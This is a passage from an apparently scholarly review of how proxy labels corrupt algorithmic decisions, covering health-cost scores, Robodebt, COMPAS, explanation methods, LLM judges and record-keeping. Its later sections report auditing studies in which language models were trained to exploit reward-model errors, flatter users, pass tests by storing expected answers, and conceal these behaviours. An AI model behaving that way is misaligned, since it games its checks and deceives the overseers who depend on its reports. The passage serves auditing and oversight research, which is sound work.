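The attribution may still help someone who knows medicine. A doctor might ask why low past spending should lower the prediction so much for a patient with twice the usual number of conditions. Another patient with 4 conditions and an average past cost of $6,000 would get a prediction of $7,800, which is $1,600 higher only because that patient spent more last year. If blood tests show that the two patients are equally ill, the doctor has found a problem with using cost to measure need.

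The doctor might also draw the wrong conclusion and ask for past cost to be removed from the formula. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that removing it can improve the selection of patients. But the model would still predict cost, and its attributions would no longer contain the −$1,600 that prompted the question.

A real attribution would also be harder to read. The synthetic copy of the hospital data has 150 inputs, including many kinds of past spending, so the $1,600 might appear as dozens of small amounts.

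### Readable rules with bad proxies

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that miscalculated welfare debts, used a rule that anyone could understand. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, typically a year. The software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of A$600 in each. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200, a person who earns A$1,000 is entitled to

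$$600-0.5\times(1{,}000-200)=\text{A\$}200.$$

The software would conclude that the student received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200. In fact she owes nothing. (The benefit rates here are invented, but the averaging works as it did in the scheme.)

Average income is a bad proxy for fortnightly income whenever work is irregular. A person who knew the rule could see this without any data and prove it with payslips, so the rule's readability made the fault easy to find. The scheme began in 2015, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until late 2019, and the delay had little to do with difficulty understanding the rule.

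A model that Rudin offers as a replacement for COMPAS has a less obvious problem. It comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, and it predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

A defendant can check this model in a few seconds, which he can't do with COMPAS. But neither its rules nor the COMPAS formula can show whether arrest is a fair measure of offending, since 19-year-old men may commit more crimes or may just be easier for police to catch.

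The rule about asthma contradicted something doctors already knew. The rule about young men matches what most people expect, whether or not the label is biased, so a judge who reads it has no reason to question it. Reading a model seems to reveal a bad target best when the target produces an absurd pattern. It works badly when the pattern agrees with the reader's assumptions, which may come from the same institution as the label.

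### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The attribution in the hospital example was exact because the formula was simple. An explanation of a complex model may be wrong about the model. Rudin argues that some inaccuracy is unavoidable, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that it is wrong for them.

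An explanation may also be accurate but leave out what matters. Rudin gives the example of heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced an image classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as $1,000 less debt for a rejected borrower. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) asked whether such changes are supported by the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing a boundary where the model's answer changes. An unjustified counterfactual may come from the model extrapolating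 into a region with no training examples.

Laugel and colleagues trained a deliberately simple model on an artificial data set. It was 98 per cent accurate, but it had a small pocket where it predicted the wrong class, and no training example of that class lay inside. A counterfactual that landed in the pocket would describe the model correctly but be useless as a guide to the world. The risk of such unjustified counterfactuals was high in several data sets, and most existing methods didn't distinguish them from justified ones. An investigator can do so only with the training data, so she needs some access to records to know whether to take an explanation seriously.

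### Do explanations help people find faults?

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing explanations on the task they are meant for, such as finding errors. Several research groups have done this, mostly between 2018 and 2023, by planting faults in the models or the data without changing the label. These faults are probably easier to find than a bad target, because an explanation at least describes the part of the system where the fault lies.

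Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as signals, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding a signal to other images switched its answer to the category linked to that signal more than 85 per cent of the time. For a sound model, the figure was below 10 per cent.

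When an image contained the tag, heat maps of the faulty model highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heat maps of the sound model, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background. The explanations also didn't clearly reveal the fault when images lacked the signal, and an engineer who didn't know about the signal might look only at such images.

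Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants got a warning about possible irrelevant signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
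|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown concept scores rejected the faulty model. The other results are slightly more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that the methods are ineffective. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. Still, with a median rating of 3, the typical participant was undecided about a model they should have rejected.

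These results count against a claim by Rudin, who is otherwise sceptical of explanations. She mentions a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one. Her claim looks too optimistic about explainable models, at least when nobody has told the user to look for printed words.

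*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the method of Adebayo and colleagues and argues that some explanations may be effective. Its measure suggests that explanations often contain information about irrelevant signals, but in a form that people tend not to see. Software that compares explanations might therefore detect this information when a human reader would miss it.

Image models are a hard test for explanations because a heat map doesn't name the features it highlights. But explanations of simpler models can cause problems too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to predict New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw a clear model with few features and its weights, while others saw a less transparent one. People with the clear model didn't follow its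 predictions significantly more closely, and they were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In a later experiment, participants with the clear model corrected its mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments, so the harm may depend on how the screen presents the information.

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Some saw predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example towards heart failure when a patient was obese. Without any model, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when they also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. The difference between those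 two figures could easily be due to chance.

Other medical studies provide less evidence about faults. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases in which the software's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will look helpful in such a study, but may be harmful when the advice is wrong.

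None of these experiments gave people a model that accurately predicted the wrong thing. A heat map that highlights the shoulders when the diagnosis concerns the lungs gives a doctor a visible clue to the fault. But an explanation of a cost model may show only medically sensible inputs, and so give no such clue. People who miss the first kind of fault would probably not do much better with the second, though this should be tested.

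### Explanations aimed at one suspected harm

Participants who had been warned did best with the method that let them check a named concept. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) develops a similar idea mathematically. In one version of its model, a lender wants accurate credit scores, and a regulator also wants a smaller gap between majority and minority applicants. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so she can either insist on a simple one or allow a complex one and inspect a summary of it.

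The summary is a regression of the lender's scores on a few variables, $x_S$. The regulator dictates the weights in the summary, and the lender does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out. Let $f_L$ be the score the lender would choose and $f_R$ the score the regulator would choose. If the simple model and the summary use the same variables, the regulator does better with the complex model when

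$$\min_\beta E\big[(f_L-f_R-x_S^\top\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_\beta E\big[(f_R-x_S^\top\beta)^2\big].$$

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model misses. Suppose the lender uses 500 variables and the regulator objects only to how it treats gaps in employment. She can fix that with a summary that includes employment gaps, and keep the useful information in the other 499 variables. If she objected to the treatment of 300 variables, a five-variable summary would leave the lender too much freedom, and a simple model might be the better choice.

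The theory also implies that the summary should use the variables that best predict where the regulator and the lender disagree. If she is worried about a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict group membership. Many explanation tools instead pick the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables to predict repayment over two years, while the simple model and the summaries used five. In the test, the lender approved everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 per cent. Both gaps in the table are in percentage points.

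| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

With a targeted summary, the complex model had a smaller gap than the simple one and was more accurate. This is good evidence that regulators need not always demand a readable model. The near-zero gap slightly overstates how well the method worked, since it holds at one approval threshold and the average predictions still differed by 4 points. Rudin could also object that a regression on five of 518 variables is a weak example of a readable model. Amsterdam's Smart Check used a more flexible readable model, and one like that might have come closer to the complex model.

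To use this method against a bad label, the regulator would replace $f_R$ with predicted illness and $f_L$ with predicted cost, both on the same scale. The targeted summary would then use the variables that best predict the difference between cost and illness, probably including past spending. But she can't identify those variables without a measure of illness, and if she had one, she could directly compare how ill equally scored patients are. So the targeted explanation lets her control a mismatch she already knows about.

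An explanation could still be useful before a system goes live, when there are no outcomes to compare. Blattner and colleagues point out that waiting for outcomes is slow, and that a bad result may be due to bad luck. Their model optimistically assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, also consider when to check a system, and distinguish checks before training, between training and use, and after use.

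A lender's explanation tool also has to be accurate. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with Blattner and Spiess to test commercial and open-source tools on lending models, and published results in 2022. Some tools reliably identified the variables behind a model's predictions, others did not, and no tool was best at everything. The tests used repayment as the target, so they couldn't show whether any tool would expose a bad target.

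### A defence from the philosophy of science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but argues that people can still learn from them. Oh thinks an explanation can produce knowledge in the same way that scientists' simplified models do, if the people using it are open about its limits and test what it suggests against other evidence.

The main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the models highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. This gave the researchers a hypothesis, which they tested by measuring the distances between islets and fat cells themselves and adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

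Oh replies to Rudin that a readable model is also a simplification of the world, so it is inconsistent to accept readable models but reject approximate explanations of a model's predictions. That seems fair for a scientist looking for ideas. It is less persuasive for a defendant or a benefit claimant, who wants to know the actual reason for a decision and gains little from a plausible approximation.

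Oh limits the argument to scientific discovery and assumes that the model is a good approximation of the thing under study. With a bad label, that assumption is in dispute. A hospital can learn about cost from an explanation of a cost model, but it will learn something false if it believes it is studying illness.

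## What changes when the objective is learned instead of written down?

An investigator can find out what an ordinary risk score predicts by looking up the name of one column, such as next year's spending or arrests within two years. There may be no such column when an institution asks a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to rank applications, triage messages or grade another system's work.

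### Where the label goes

Suppose a housing office asks a language model to rank tenants' letters by urgency. The office's instruction names the target, but how the model responds depends on training that its developer finished earlier. The model first learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. People then compared pairs of answers to many kinds of request, and the developer used their choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts human approval. If the reward model gives answers $a$ and $b$ to request $x$ the scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is, in the usual version,

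$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

An answer whose score $r$ is one point higher than another's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high average $r$. Some developers use another language model's grades instead of human comparisons.

The reward model is a proxy for the raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for a good answer. The raters may never have seen a tenant's letter. If the finished model ranks letters in fluent English higher, the cause could be the text it was first trained on, the raters' preferences, the reward model's errors or the wording of the office's request. The model's effective objective, meaning whatever its rankings favour in practice, may not be written in any document.

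Some of the tests for a bad label still work. An investigator can compare how urgent the tenants' problems turned out to be across letters with the same rank, because this needs only ranks and outcomes. But she has no recorded label to compare with the ranks, and few people outside the developer could retrain the model with one choice changed. If the office trains a language model on its own past rankings, the training data has a label column again, although behaviour from the earlier training may remain.

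### An audit for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could uncover an objective they had not been told about. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly.

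Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable topic.

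This result can't show whether the internals or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both and the other team had neither. The data were also unusually informative, since they included documents describing the errors that the model exploited. A search of a commercial model's training data might find many ratings, but probably no description of what they reward.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeats the game with AI agents in place of human teams. A single agent uncovered the objective 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that both the tools for reading internals and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent saw from internal features that the model might be recommending bottled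 water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so their success rates may be lower on a new case.

Training data can also reveal a habit that nobody deliberately trained into a model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns in the text from the later stages of training Tulu-3, a language model. They found that maths questions in a particular format made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

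### Looking inside compared with asking questions

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare tools that read a model's internals with methods that use only its behaviour. Neither gives the investigator the training data, so they test only part of the access that the successful human teams had.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example chats. All of them then received either milder or stronger training not to reveal it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

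With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that used internals helped in only some cases. Among models with the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents, but only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent for those that had learned from chats. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

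The agent was part of the problem because it often failed to use good evidence. One model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

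Learning from documents also made models much easier to investigate. The best behavioural tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models. On chat-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The model in the original game had learned about reward models from documents too, so it may have been a fairly easy case.

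The other benchmark looks more like a decision system. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named inputs. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the inputs. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false reasons based on irrelevant inputs, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

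An AI investigator saw ten decisions from a model, sometimes with one extra source of information, and tried to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the percentage the investigator got right.

| What the investigator had | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
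| Decisions and the best internal tool | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| A vote among simple rules that fit the decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when the reasons were true and did slight harm when they were false. An investigator can't tell in advance whether they are true, and internal access helped with this problem. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each input affected the decision, added 4 to 6 points whatever reasons the model gave. Most other internal tools added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' readings mostly reflected which input was present rather than whether the decision depended on it.

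The last row weakens the case for internal access. A simple program that couldn't see the model's internals sampled rules that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. It came close to the best internal tool when the model's reasons were false, although it was given the form of the rule. The benefit of internal access also shrank as the number of decisions grew. With three decisions instead of ten, the best tool led by about 10 points where explanations were missing or false. An investigator with thousands of past decisions from a housing office would probably gain less from internal access.

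Anthropic reports a similar result on its Alignment Science Blog. AI predictors had to judge whether a specific change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Those with tools for reading the model's internals did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

### Why a biased judge can't reliably find the best system

Institutions can also use a language model as a judge to grade other systems' work. Suppose a city wants to choose between two systems for answering complaints, and the judge gives system A an average of 0.80 and system B an average of 0.75. If the judge is equally generous to both, A is better. But if A writes longer answers and the judge overrates them by 0.10, A's true average is 0.70 and B is better. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would measure the two averages more precisely without showing which system is better.

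*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure using only the judge's scores can avoid this problem. Suppose a procedure picks A with probability $q$. The scores look the same in both situations, so $q$ must be the same too. The procedure is wrong with probability $1-q$ if A is better and $q$ if B is better, and at least one of these probabilities is 50 per cent or more.

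The proof assumes that the judge's bias can differ between systems by any amount. If the bias is the same for every system, it doesn't change their order, just as a label that understates everyone's merit equally doesn't change the order of the people it ranks. In the example, the judge's choice would also be safe if the city knew that the difference in bias was less than 0.05.

Human checks supply the missing information. Let $F$ be the judge's score for an answer and $Y$ the score a human reviewer would give it. For system $k$, the true average is

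$$\theta_k=E[F\mid k]+E[Y-F\mid k].$$

The city can estimate the first term cheaply from thousands of the judge's scores. It can estimate the second, the average correction, by having people review a random sample. If reviewers on average score A's answers 0.10 lower than the judge does, and B's answers the same as the judge does, the corrected averages are 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B.

It is tempting to review mainly the answers that the judge seems unsure about, but a plain average of the reviewed cases can then be wrong however many there are. For example, suppose the judge overrates 800 easy cases by 0.02 and 200 difficult ones by 0.30, so its true average error is 0.076. If reviewers check all the difficult cases and a random tenth of the easy ones, the plain average error among the 280 checked cases is 0.22. To correct this, the city divides each checked case's error by that case's chance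 of review, so each easy case counts ten times:

$$\frac{80\times 10\times 0.02+200\times 0.30}{1{,}000}=0.076.$$

This works only if the city records those chances and gives every case some chance of review.

Reviewers therefore don't need to check everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Ao and colleagues tested their method on choosing a model to classify customer support tickets. It chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90 per cent. The later version shows that once a person has recorded the correct category for a ticket, reviewers can use that record to grade every system that handled it.

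The method treats the reviewers' verdict as the truth. If the city's reviewers also prefer long answers, the corrected scores will still favour A, so $Y$ is a proxy label too. Later outcomes, such as whether the customer's problem came back, might reveal this.

A developer that compares versions of a language model by their average reward faces the same difficulty, since the reward model may overrate one version more than another. Training can make this worse because it favours answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

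### Replacing unreadable text with a rubric

An institution can avoid some of these problems by using a language model to extract facts from documents and a separate model with a named label to do the ranking. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) compared this approach with the more common practice of turning each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that people can't interpret.

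One study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. It treated those scores as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by $b$ points on average. The models trained on these labels did not have gender as an input.

To measure a model's bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version by changing names, pronouns and similar clues, and then compared the predicted scores. If a model predicts the biased labels as well as its inputs allow, the average advantage of the male version is

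$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_0+2b\,\Delta.$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. $\Delta$ is the probability, given the model's inputs, that the male version is a man's application, minus the same probability for the female version. The factor of 2 appears because men gain $b$ points and women lose $b$.

For embeddings, $\Delta$ was 0.912 and $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.67, so the model initially favoured the female versions. With $b=1$, the formula gives a male advantage of

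$$-0.67+2\times 1\times 0.912\approx 1.15\text{ points}.$$

If the inputs contained no information about gender, $\Delta$ would be zero and the biased labels would add nothing to this measure. Removing gendered words left some of that information in place. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could still use embeddings of the edited applications to tell which was which 81 per cent of the time, down from 99.6 per cent before the edits.

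$\text{bias}_0$ matters for diagnosis because it shows that a gap between the two versions can appear even when the label is unbiased. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed relevant information, such as details of past academic performance, and that gender served as a stand-in for it. They suggest that missing information could also explain why an Amazon hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a result usually blamed on biased hiring records. An investigator who finds a gap by swapping names therefore still has to work out its cause.

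For the alternative, the researchers and admissions staff wrote a rubric of 396 items, including grades in particular courses, work experience and the strength of recommendations. A language model filled in the rubric for each applicant, and the researchers trained a prediction model on the answers. This prediction model showed almost no bias at any value of $b$. The top fifth of applicants it chose included more women and had higher original scores than the top fifth chosen by any other method tested. With embeddings and $b=2.5$, the top fifth included almost no women.

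The embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric did, but the original scores less accurately. This is expected from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem, since the extra information in the embeddings mostly helped to predict the bias.

The test somewhat favoured the rubric, because staff from the same admissions office supplied both its criteria and the scores that counted as the truth, and because the added bias depended only on gender. A real bias might also affect how much weight the model gives to a legitimate item. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women could make the model undervalue it. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Still, the rubric lets a person check whether an applicant took calculus, or ask why public service counts for so little, and a list of unnamed numbers allows neither.

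### What an attribution for a language model can support

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that explanations made after training, such as feature attributions, come with no guarantee unless the model's training supports them. In their view, a faithful attribution must correctly predict what happens when somebody changes an input or an internal feature, and the training must have covered such changes.

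An investigator might replace the words "no heating" in a tenant's letter with a blank and see the urgency score fall by three points. If the model's training never included blanks, the blank itself may have caused some of the fall. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features inside a model, can find different ones when they start from different random numbers, and a feature can describe the model's activity without affecting the output. Two models with the same accuracy can also produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

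The researchers work for Guide Labs and were presenting their own solution, the language model Steerling-8B. Its training hides words at random, so a missing word is a familiar input. It also has a layer of named concepts, whose contributions, plus a separately reported remainder, add up exactly to the output. On standard tests, it came within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

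This would make attributions more reliable descriptions of the model, though the concepts' names could still mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. As with a risk score, even a reliable attribution would not show whether the housing office's rankings match urgency.

An attribution that isn't guaranteed to be faithful can still suggest something to test, much as Oh argued about scientific models. Madsen and colleagues accept that each method can in principle succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that was biased against the regulation of AI. An agent that could only chat with the model discovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent discovered it in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. The model's answers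 revealed the bias, so the conclusion didn't depend on the features being faithful.

*Pando* also suggests that internal tools are better at producing leads than at giving complete accounts. For models that were not trained to explain their decisions, the best tool raised a score for naming the right inputs from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but raised the accuracy of predicted decisions by less than 5 points. In a housing case, an investigator who knew which inputs matter would know which details to vary in a query audit.

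The sparse autoencoder was not the best source of ideas even for the bias against regulation, which two purely behavioural tools found in 15 of 16 runs. Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but it often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

### How far the findings apply to deployed systems

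A planted objective may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues briefly trained each model in a single behaviour, and they note that such training can leave easily read traces in a model's internals. A preference for fluent letters might instead come from many parts of a model's training and leave no distinct trace.

In another respect, the planted objectives were harder to find, because the researchers trained their models to conceal them. Nobody would have an obvious reason to train a housing office's ranking model to do the same.

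The biggest difference is that a benchmark has an answer key. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test on 32 medical prediction models, which resemble risk scores much more than chatbots do. The researchers planted flaws in the models' output, and a language model looked for them by submitting invented cases. It found the planted flaws in 96 per cent of runs but also reported many problems that failed a check on the prediction model itself. The unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients no more often than those from a simple regression scan.

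For the housing office, such a tool might correctly show that the model ranks fluent letters higher. The ranking could be an error, or tenants who write fluently could be reporting more urgent problems. To find out, somebody would have to inspect a random sample of the homes.

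## Which records and legal rights make a later diagnosis possible?

The housing office would learn little from inspecting the tenants' homes if it had already deleted the letters and the ranks the software gave them. Tests for a bad label compare records that somebody had to keep, often for a year or more before anyone suspected a fault. Institutions delete many records in that time, and outsiders may have no right to see the rest.

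### The records each diagnosis needs

| Record | What an investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The stated target and the reasons for the label | Tell a bad label from a sound one put to the wrong use |
| The labels the designers rejected, and why | Judge whether a better label was available, and choose one for retraining |
| A snapshot of the training data | Retrain with only the label changed, or see who was missing |
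| Each model version, with its threshold and dates | Tell a changed model from a changed population |
| Inputs, score and decision for each case, with times | Compare people with equal scores, find coding errors, or spot a score that echoes staff |
| Overrides, with reasons | Find the kinds of case where staff think the score is wrong |
| Later outcomes, from more than one source | Check the score against the target as well as the label |
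| A random sample decided without the score | Learn how often the system misses people it should have selected |

The stated target matters because institutions reuse scores for new purposes. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that COMPAS was originally meant to find people who would need more social services after prison. Courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. A label that is good enough for offering services may be inadequate for detention decisions, and an investigator who doesn't know the original purpose may blame the designers for a decision the courts made.

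Records of rejected labels are easy to lose. At CarCorp, the final specification would have included only the chosen label, a credit score above 500. Someone reading it later could not have known that the team had wanted to use dealers' own decisions but had too few of them. With that history, the reader would know which label to try next and that she would have to get the data from the dealers.

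A snapshot is necessary because databases change. Suppose a hospital trains a model in January on last year's bills, and insurers dispute and revise some of those bills by June. If an investigator then retrains the model on the live database with illness as the label, she changes both the label and the other data. If the model now selects different patients, she can't tell which change was responsible.

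An investigator can sometimes recover missing outcomes from another agency's files, but not a random sample that nobody took, because the score has already influenced every past case. The reasons for choosing a label also become hard to recover once the people who chose it have left. An institution therefore has to decide before launch which of these records to collect, even though it has the least reason to expect a failure then.

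All the records also have to refer to the same cases. Rotterdam's inputs, for instance, were of limited use without the fraud labels.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means rerunning a past decision with the model version and inputs that produced it. Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* that AI systems should be able to do this, and also to rerun the decision with altered inputs. If a security camera raises a false alarm, an engineer could replay the video with different parts masked until the alarm stops.

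Suppose a benefits office refuses a man in March because his score is 71 and the limit is 70. He appeals in October, after the office has retrained its model. The new version gives him 64, but this doesn't show that the March decision was wrong. To reproduce that decision, the office needs the March model, the March inputs and the code that prepared them. If that run gives 71, the records match the decision. The man then says that he missed one appointment, not the three in his file. The office reruns the March model with one missed appointment and gets 58, so the refusal depended on the disputed entry.

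The log has to contain the inputs as the model received them. In Allegheny County, where database queries returned zeros, such a log would have contained the zeros. A replay would have reproduced the wrong score exactly, and anyone who compared the log with the family's file would have seen why. A replay from the family's file alone would have produced a different score without revealing the cause.

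A successful replay is weak evidence that a score was right. A hospital could reproduce every score it had ever given and still have no sign that cost was a bad measure of illness. Replay can reveal faults in how a system runs, but an investigator has to retrain the model or look at outcomes to test the label.

Replaying a decision is also harder with a rented language model, because the vendor may withdraw the version that made it and the output is often partly random. An office can at least store the full prompt, the answer and the model version. Published information may not be enough for outsiders. The Australian Ombudsman raised this doubt about the aged-care tool.

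### From what happened to why

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) describes the broader principle of traceability, which requires that a system's owner be able to establish how the system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll examined AI principles and policy documents from around the world and found gaps between what they require of software and what the available tools can do.

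Traceability in this sense needs both records from a system, such as logs of its use and results, and records about it, such as training data, validation criteria, risk assessments and staff manuals. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues draw this distinction in *Accountability Capture*. Replay relies mostly on the logs, whereas an argument about the label needs the documents on how people built the system.

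A chain of records can be complete and still contain no good reason for the choices it documents. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one technical definition under which each element of a software product should establish "its reason for existing", but argues that the traced record doesn't settle whether an element does so. A hospital might link each score to a model version, each version to a column of costs, and the column to a message in which a manager approved it. The records would be complete, but the manager might have given no reason except that the hospital had cost data for every patient.

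### Selbst and Barocas on how a model was made

Selbst and Barocas argue that an account of how people made a model can matter more than an account of how it computes. They call a model inscrutable if people can't follow its rules even when they inspect it, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Most laws and technical methods deal with inscrutability.

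People who can read a rule still have to judge it, and they usually rely on intuition. Intuition can catch an absurd rule, such as the one about asthma, but it is little help in judging a pattern that is strange but accurate. Much of the point of machine learning is to find such patterns.

Selbst and Barocas want to know what values and constraints shaped how the problem was defined, how these affected the model, and how staff use its output. Their main example is lending. A lender that wants to avoid losses may predict default, while one that wants to maximise profit may predict profit per applicant. Suppose applicant A has a 2 per cent chance of default and will bring in $50, and applicant B has a 10 per cent chance and will bring in $200 after expected losses. The lender avoiding losses would prefer A, and the lender maximising profit would prefer B. A person reading either formula would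 see which inputs raised the score, but not why the lender had chosen that goal.

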